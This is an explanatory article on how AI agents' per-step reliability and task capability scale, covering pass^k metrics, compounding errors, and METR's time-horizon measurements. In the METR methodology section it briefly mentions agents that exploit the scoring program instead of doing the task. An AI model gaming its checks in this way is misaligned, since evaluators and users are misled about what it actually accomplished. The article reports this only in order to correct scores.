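# Per-step reliability and task capability in the scaling of AI agents

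## What per-step reliability and task capability mean

Per-step reliability and task capability both describe how well an AI agent works. An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. It may search the web, edit files, run programs or write to customers, and it reads the result before it acts again. Per-step reliability is the probability that the agent gets a step right, given that it got the earlier steps right. Task capability is which tasks the agent can complete at all, and how hard they can be. A long task offers many chances to go wrong, so an agent with every skill the task requires may still fail it more often than not. Researchers disagree about whether per-step reliability and task capability improve at the same pace as models get larger and newer.

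### Agents, tasks, runs and steps

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and schedules checks. The same model may succeed more or less often in a different harness, so a success rate applies to the model and harness together. A task is a piece of work with a criterion for success, and a run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of measurements of AI models, the research organisation METR adds the condition that a task must not split trivially into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

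A step is one unit of work within a task whose result can be right or wrong. This definition leaves the size of the unit open, and the choice affects how many steps and errors are counted. Wang and colleagues discuss a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions but made only two changes to anything outside itself, the new account name and the misdirected message. The 81 turns of waiting could count as 81 errors or as the consequence of one. Per-step reliability avoids this problem because it is measured only on steps where every earlier step was correct.

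The length of a run also doesn't show how long the task is. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) record two lengths for every task: the time a person would need and the number of tool calls in a correct solution. They keep these measures separate because they can diverge considerably from one kind of work to another.

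Steps are easier to define in laboratory tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Each step is one lookup and one addition. Even with steps defined this way, their "step accuracy" differs from per-step reliability because it credits a correct addition to a total that was already wrong. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states both the unit and the condition for counting a step as correct.

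For tasks without natural steps, researchers mostly measure length in human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. An agent's time horizon is the human time of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, 80% or 99%. A 50% time horizon of two hours therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent may finish them in minutes.

### What the word "reliability" covers

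Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this definition does not transfer directly to agents. There is no agreement on whether reaching the right result by an unsafe route counts as a failure, and nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter.

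In writing about agents, "reliability" has at least three meanings: accuracy on a single step, consistency between runs of the same task, and completion of long tasks. These can differ widely. Suppose an agent has to enter fifty receipts into an expense claim, and one wrong entry spoils the claim. If the agent always misreads the one receipt in a foreign currency, its accuracy per receipt is 98% and its runs are perfectly consistent, but it never completes the task. If it instead has an independent 2% chance of misreading each receipt, its accuracy is still 98%, but it completes about 36% of claims (0.98 to the power of 50), and nobody can predict which ones.

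Authors also define capability and reliability differently. Khanal and colleagues define capability as success on a single attempt and reliability as success on every one of several attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses similar definitions. Rabanser and colleagues define reliability more broadly, to include consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, the ability of an agent to predict its own failures, and limits on the harm those failures cause. A drawback of the narrower usage is that an average success rate combines how many tasks an agent can do with how often it does them.

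### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents are tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. Agent A always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task, independently on each run. After one run per task, both score about 60%, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

Two standard metrics summarise repeated runs of a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Evaluators average both over the tasks. When k is 1, the two are equal and are usually written pass@1.

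Agent A solves 60% of the tasks in all five runs and the rest in none, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. Agent B's chance of failing all five runs of a task is 0.4^5, or about 1%, so its pass@5 is 99%. Its chance of succeeding in all five is 0.6^5, so its pass^5 is 7.8%.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99% | 7.8% |

Agent B has the wider capability, since it can succeed at any task on the benchmark, but Agent A is the one a user could trust. On a task that neither agent has attempted before, both have the same 40% risk of failure. After one trial, though, the user knows whether A can do the task and can rely on that result from then on, while a trial of B shows almost nothing about its next run. Rabanser and colleagues make the same contrast at the same 60% accuracy, and judge the agent that always succeeds on the same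 tasks to be far more manageable. Their score for consistency of outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. A scores 1, the maximum, and B scores only 0.04.

The ranking reverses if the user has an easy, dependable way to check results. The user can then rerun B until it passes, which takes fewer than two attempts on average, while no number of attempts gets A through the other 40% of tasks. The uses of the two measures reflect this difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used pass@k for programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out a correct answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for simulated customer service, where a customer who receives the wrong refund gains nothing from the agent getting it right in other conversations.

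Evaluators have to estimate pass^k and pass@k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate of pass@k is the share with at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With six successes in ten runs, six of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 2.4%. Every set of five includes a success, because only four runs failed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. If the task's true success rate is 60%, the correct figures are 7.8% and 99%. Estimates for a single task are rough, and only the average over many tasks deserves much weight.

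Raising the benchmark score to the power k can replace repeated runs only if runs are independent and every task has the same success rate. For agent A, it would give 7.8%, when the true figure is 60%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides the variance in outcomes into a part between tasks and a part between runs of the same task. All of A's variance is between tasks, and all of B's is between runs. An evaluator who wants a more precise success rate for A therefore has to add tasks, because rerunning the old ones would give the same results.

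Real agents fall between A and B, though some pairs differ almost as much as A and B do. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models twenty times on each of 507 office and customer-service tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.3% and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, 57.4%, a gap well within the margin of error. But Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once and 18% all twenty times (pass^20), while GPT-6 Astra solved 71% at least once and 47% all twenty times. GPT-6 Astra either always or never solved 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi-K3.

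Even Kimi-K3 differs noticeably from agent B. If it had a 57% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed twenty times in a row, so an 18% pass^20 means that some tasks were much easier for it than others. In discussions of time horizons, heterogeneity means differences in difficulty between tasks that take people the same amount of time. These differences are large. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

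### Scaling, and three questions that data can answer

One quantity scales with another if it changes in a regular way as the other grows. Studies of agents use several measures of growth. Model size is the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training. Release date is the easiest measure to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because newer models differ from older ones in size, data, training methods and harness all at once. A trend by release date therefore shows how fast the field is progressing, but not which of these differences is responsible.

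Task capability and reliability can both improve with scale, but at different rates. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time of the best models' 50% time horizon at six to seven months. Rabanser and colleagues compared fifteen models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose substantially while the overall reliability score improved only slightly. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities, but determining whether reliability keeps up with capability requires a narrower question.

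Simple arithmetic gives a common scale for comparing the fall in per-step error rate with the rise in capability. If steps fail independently and no error can be repaired, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, in steps, of the tasks that an agent completes half the time. A time horizon that doubles while the error rate falls by only a tenth would point to some other source of progress, such as better recovery from mistakes. This comparison is fair only if the steps stay equally hard. Newer agents take on harder tasks, and a constant error rate on harder steps is an improvement. A score near 100% on one easy step can also hide differences that determine whether a model completes a long task. Nearly all the models that Sinha and colleagues tested got the first addition right, but the larger ones kept the running total correct for many more turns.

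A cautious user would accept a success rate like 99%, but the time horizon at 50% is much easier to measure. The 50% measurement is enough if the ratio between the two horizons stays fixed across models, because the 99% horizon will then follow the same trend some way behind. METR expects roughly this, because its 50% and 80% horizons have moved together. The fixed ratio is still an assumption, since nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and METR considers doing so impossible without much larger and cleaner benchmarks.

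Finally, the error rate may change as a task goes on. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and at double that length the success rate falls to 25%. If the hazard rate rises during a task, agents would do worse on long tasks than short tests suggest. One possible cause is self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues' term for a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. The hazard rate could also fall, for instance if most failures come from misreading the instructions early on, and long tasks would then be safer than short tests suggest.

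The answers matter most to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. If a person reviews each result before it takes effect, an occasional failure wastes some time. Without review, the failure reaches the customer or the database. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. An office that gave such an agent twenty unrelated jobs a day would have a day without failures about one day in eight. METR warns against assuming that an agent can be trusted with tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, and notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. If the error rate is steady and the ratio of horizons is fixed, a manager can use published 50% horizons to estimate how long a job to hand over. Otherwise, the manager has to test the agent repeatedly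 on full-length jobs.

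## How small errors add up over many steps

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of steps that must all go right, like the fifty receipts in the expense claim. If per-step reliability is a constant p, the agent gets all n steps right with probability p^n.

The longest task that the agent completes with probability s has n = ln s / ln p steps, which follows from setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms. Sinha and colleagues derive the same expression and call the result the horizon length. They round it up because they define the horizon as the first step at which success drops below s. The table below rounds it down to the last whole step at which the agent still meets the target.

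| Per-step reliability p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Apart from rounding, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon and 69 times the 99% horizon for any p, because ln p cancels out of the division. So if this model holds, the ratio between horizons is fixed, as METR expects. A user who wants 99% success can give tasks of only ten steps to an agent that finishes tasks of nearly 700 steps half the time.

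When the per-step error rate, 1 − p, is a few per cent or less, ln p is very close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer.

### Plateaus and sudden jumps

Suppose four successive models score 98%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% on a test of single steps. Each model makes half as many errors as the one before, so the 50% horizon grows from 34 steps to 69, 138 and 277. A chart of the scores would still seem to level off, because the gains shrink from one point to half a point to a quarter. Sinha and colleagues open their paper with this argument. They also work out the step accuracy that would produce a steady doubling of the horizon, like the seven-month doubling that METR had measured on software tasks. If t is the number of doublings since the horizon was one step, the accuracy is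 2^(−1/2^t), which flattens towards 100% as t grows.

This calculation shows that task length can grow exponentially even as the score flattens. The growth will continue only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, and each halving may be harder than the last. These halvings are also hard to detect with short tests. On 1,000 questions, the last two models in the example would make about five errors and two or three errors, a difference that chance or a few mislabelled answers could easily produce.

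On an all-or-nothing test, the same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each answer consists of 20 tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model generates one at a time, and the grader accepts an answer only if every token is correct. As accuracy per token rises from 70% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 1%, 12%, 36% and 82%. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the larger models had suddenly acquired an ability that the smaller ones lacked.

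Researchers had called such jumps "emergent abilities". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of them to the choice of metric. When they graded the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how much of each answer was wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing harsher metrics. But a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that continuous metrics smooth out only some jumps. For example, models that differ only in the random seed used for training can fall into two groups, one with a skill and one without. Still, a long task is an all-or-nothing test with many steps, so a sudden rise in the number of tasks an agent completes can come from a gradual rise in per-step reliability.

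### The square of the horizon in imitation learning

Robotics researchers worked on compounding errors well before anyone built agents from language models. In imitation learning, a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict what the expert did in each situation. But when the task is driving, a good driver rarely strays to the edge of the road, so the demonstrations contain few examples of how to get back. A system that drifts there has to act in an unfamiliar situation and may drift further.

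*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived a bound on losses from accumulated errors, which grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a simple form of the bound, in which a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that this mistake can spoil.

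The paper gives a formula for one such case, from earlier work by Kääriäinen. The formula fits a task as simple as copying a "yes" or "no" forward, where one error makes every later answer wrong until a second error reverses it. With ε at 1%, it gives about 0.5 wrong answers over 10 steps and 29 over 100. If errors had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

In these bounds ε corresponds to 1 − p, since both describe steps with no earlier error. The chance of making any mistake in T steps is still at most Tε, so the square doesn't mean that p^n is too optimistic. Only the number of mistakes after the first grows faster. That number matters for a car, which can leave the road by one metre or by fifty, but not for a task that a single error has already ruined.

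Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner performs the task, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the correct action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

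*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that plain behaviour cloning can often avoid the square too. It analysed learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner for giving a low probability to the expert's actual choice. The older analysis bounded the average error per step and then multiplied by the length of the task, while the newer one bounds the learner's departure from the expert over the whole sequence at once. If the learner uses the same parameters at every step and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in reward grows in proportion to the length when every step carries its own reward. The shortfall doesn't grow with length when the total reward has a fixed range, as in a task that simply succeeds or fails.

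Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the same number of demonstrations, the learners did as well on long tasks as on short ones, or slightly better. Simplified text-generation experiments gave broadly similar but less clear results.

Language models meet two of the theorem's conditions, since they share parameters across steps and learn to predict text with the logarithmic loss. But the theorem also requires that the learner be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Human writers don't always continue the same text in the same way, and when the expert's choices are partly random, the dependence on the square of the number of steps can return unless mistakes are recoverable. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that works for longer than any example in its training data, because it compares learners that have seen full-length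 demonstrations.

### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, began using the p^n formula as an argument against large language models in general. These models are autoregressive: they generate each token from the tokens before it, including those they have already generated. In the slides for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) pictured all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer falls to half after about 70 tokens, or a few sentences.

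The argument is weakest in its assumptions about e. In an interview the same month, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). An answer that contains a slip and then corrects it can still be correct, so e should count only the errors that the model never repairs. The chance of success decays exponentially only if e stays above some positive minimum however long the text gets. If e shrinks fast enough as the text goes on, the chance of success levels off above zero.

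The online discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* contains most of the main replies and counter-replies. In it, a defender of LeCun writing as Razied pointed out that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues later presented the same doubling as good news. The two sides agree on the arithmetic, and the practical difference is how often one expects the error rate to halve.

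The writer Gwern replied to LeCun that models which reason in writing before they answer sometimes correct their own wrong results, so the probability of error can fall as a text gets longer. Razied accepted this point about factual mistakes but argued that a long text would still carry the model far from its training data, into situations where it has no examples to follow. If a model's predictions differ from human writing by even a small average amount τ per token, a typical text of n tokens from the model is less probable as human writing by a factor of about e^(−nτ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Another participant answered that improbable text need not be wrong. The probabilities of long sequences diverge in this way for almost any two sources, and a useful model needs only to choose sensible next steps, not to reproduce what a human would have written.

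Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, argues that the algebra behind LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, is valid but may not describe the systems people run. Miranda proposes comparing it with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back on track. If the two-state model fits success rates at different lengths better, LeCun's formula is the wrong description. Miranda expects the contrast to be clearest when a language model works with a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, which rejects invalid steps and lets the language model try again.

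Later models went well beyond what LeCun's argument would suggest. In 2024 LeCun listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things that autoregressive models were not good for. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. To have an even chance of writing that many lines without an unrepaired error, a system would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines. Lean makes the task much easier because it exposes faulty steps while they can still be replaced. Outside checking isn't always necessary. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn when it could reason first.

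In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun calls systems "no longer pure LLMs" if they generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose among them. By this definition, the original argument still applies to a model that writes one answer with no search or checking. It is much weaker against agents, which can run a program, read the error message and fix the bug. Models that correct themselves within a single stream of text would still count as pure LLMs, since they are autoregressive.

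### Four assumptions

The p^n model assumes that errors are independent, all steps are equally difficult, every step is essential, and the agent never recovers from an error. For a 100-step task with an average reliability of 99% per step, it predicts that the agent will succeed 37% of the time.

If half of an agent's 100-step runs contain no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate at every step, its average per-step reliability is 99% and it completes 57% of its runs. That is more than it would complete if errors were independent at the same average rate, because clustering puts many of the errors in runs that have already failed. If the errors were evenly spaced, with exactly one in every hundred steps, every run would fail.

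Per-step reliability covers only steps with no earlier error, so multiplying the reliabilities of successive steps gives the exact chance of an error-free run, even if the steps aren't independent. Using average accuracy over all steps instead, including those after a mistake, makes the estimate too low, because self-conditioning lowers that average but has no effect on steps before the first error.

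An agent succeeds less often when reliability varies between the steps of a task than when every step is equally reliable. If each of 100 steps is 99% reliable, the agent completes the task 37% of the time. Success falls to 35% if ten steps are 90% reliable and the rest are certain, and to 25% if two steps have a 50% chance of success and the rest are certain. In both cases, the average reliability is still 99%. Variation between tasks raises the overall success rate, because an agent can complete nearly all the easy tasks even if it fails most of the hard ones. Steps may also become harder as the agent has more earlier work to keep track of, in which case reliability measured on short tasks will overstate success on long ones.

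*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that length matters much less than the standard formula implies, because errors concentrate at a few "key tokens". At these tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, the correct continuation depends on distant context or outside knowledge. The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Its model uses separate error rates for key tokens and other tokens: P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k), where k of the n tokens are key tokens and e_non approaches zero as context accumulates.

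The conclusion depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the text. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are always right. The whole text then has a 40% chance of being correct. If the text becomes four times longer, that chance falls to 3% if k grows in proportion to length, 16% if k grows with the square root of length, and 34% if k grows with the logarithm. It stays at 40% if k stops growing. If key tokens remain 9% of the text, the chance of a correct text still decays exponentially with length, but more slowly than if every token had a 1% error rate.

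Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than the length of the text, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. Their model also describes tokens, and an agent's steps are larger than tokens. A longer job may well require proportionally more decisions, unless most of the extra work is repetition.

The agent is more likely to succeed if not every step has to be correct. If the 100-step task can tolerate any one error, the agent completes it 74% of the time. If only 50 of the steps affect the result, it succeeds 61% of the time. Much of what a model writes can tolerate some errors. A clumsy synonym in an email rarely changes what happens next, though a wrong account number in a bank transfer does.

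The p^n formula assumes that an agent never recovers from an error, so an agent that notices and repairs its errors does better than p^n. The size of the gain depends on how many errors it detects and whether they can still be undone, so repair is more likely to help with a broken test in a program than with a message already sent to a customer. The agent may also introduce new errors by "correcting" work that was right.

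These departures can offset one another, so a success rate on long tasks isn't enough to determine the per-step reliability. An agent that completes half of its 69-step tasks behaves as though p were 99%. It may make an error on one step in a hundred and repair none, or make an error on one step in ten and repair nine out of ten. Both kinds of agent would have the same horizon, but the second would depend far more on noticing and undoing its mistakes.

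## How time horizons are measured at different success rates

METR measures the length of its tasks by how long they take humans, because the tasks don't divide into steps of equal size. For each model, it fits a curve relating success rate to task length and reads both the 50% and the 80% horizon off that curve. The shape of the curve therefore determines how much one can infer from a 50% horizon about higher success rates.

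### From timed people to a success curve

The method begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as pass or fail. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note by the statistician Alexander Barry, reports that these tasks take humans from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours.

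METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts only. If one successful attempt takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no usable timings for a task, an expert estimates its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 29% of the tasks rely on such estimates.

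METR then chooses a harness for the model by testing on a small, separate set of tasks, and runs every task in the suite six times independently. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct their scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which the probability of success falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of the time a human takes, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten minutes to twenty. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs from its own data and refits the curve each time.

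### The formula for the 80% horizon

The curve gives the probability of success on a task of human time t as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because (t/h)^β equals 1 when t equals h. The slope β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8. Then (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, and so

t80 / t50 = 4^(−1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is about 5.5, so the slope is β = ln 4 / ln 5.5, or about 0.81. With this slope, the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

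The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope, β. The 50% horizon is four times as long as the 80% horizon when β is 1, and ten times as long when β is 0.6. If all models had the same slope, their 50% and 80% horizons would double at the same pace.

### The record from 2025 to November 2026

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks and models going back to GPT-2, released in 2019. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by a critic writing as shash42, criticizes the suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the leading models of 2025.

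In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes, and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Only the estimate that dropped by 57% fell outside its earlier confidence interval.

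The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both the old suite and the new one. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and for models released since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89. METR's long-run figure of six to seven months averages a slower early period with a faster recent one.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few tasks long enough to test the model, and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses than for shorter tasks. Cotra adds that, of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

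A few tasks could change such an estimate substantially. When Barry removed the 34 tasks that METR had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

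METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is between the figures that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and since 2024.

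The update also tested models on work that depends on judgment, where they did much worse. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Such training is much harder when success takes months to confirm or nobody can define it precisely.

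These results support part of an earlier criticism by Nathan Witkin, who called METR's software tasks contrived and its sample of human testers small and biased (Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). A week-long horizon on automatically scored tasks doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of any office job. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that even within computer work, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

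### Whether the 50% and 80% horizons grow together

METR describes the trends in its 50% and 80% horizons as "very similar" and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. But the two horizons aren't separate measurements. Kwa explains that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the data independently. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the fitted curve may flatten and cross 80% at a shorter task length. This lowers the 80% horizon even though the model hasn't become worse at anything. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" in the original work.

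METR's estimates for four models don't show a constant ratio. The last column of the table is calculated from the two horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | about 70 min | 10 | 0.6 |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. The comparison is rough, because METR measured Opus 4.6 on the newer suite and after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure. The correction can't explain why the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon grew, because the mistake had made all the curves too flat. Without it, the ratios for the three older models would be even smaller.

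The growing ratio may still come from the curve fitting rather than from the models. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail even those. A steep curve would make such failures extremely improbable, so the fitted curve is flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To measure this effect, Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though its results were strictly better.

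Barry also fitted about ten other kinds of curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and one from survival analysis, which treats a failed task like a death. For Opus 4.6, the horizons estimated from the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Barry then tested each curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models gave the best predictions. With this curve, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours and its 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours, a ratio of 5.2.

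Giving every model the same slope makes the two trends exactly parallel by assumption. The shared slope predicts better, which shows that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model, but not that the slopes are equal. The evidence is consistent with METR's expectation but is only a weak test of it.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If a task listed at 15 minutes really takes an hour, agents will fail it more often than they would a true 15-minute task, and the 80% horizon will come out too short. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest listed times, so the best models seem to have longer 50% horizons than they really do.

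To correct for this, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It adds further random errors to the human times, records how the horizons change as the errors grow, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizons without errors. For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between them fell from ten to six, much closer to the ratio for GPT-5. The size of the correction is very uncertain. In the simulations, adding errors about as large as those already in the data sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

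### Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

An 80% horizon is harder to interpret than it seems because tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

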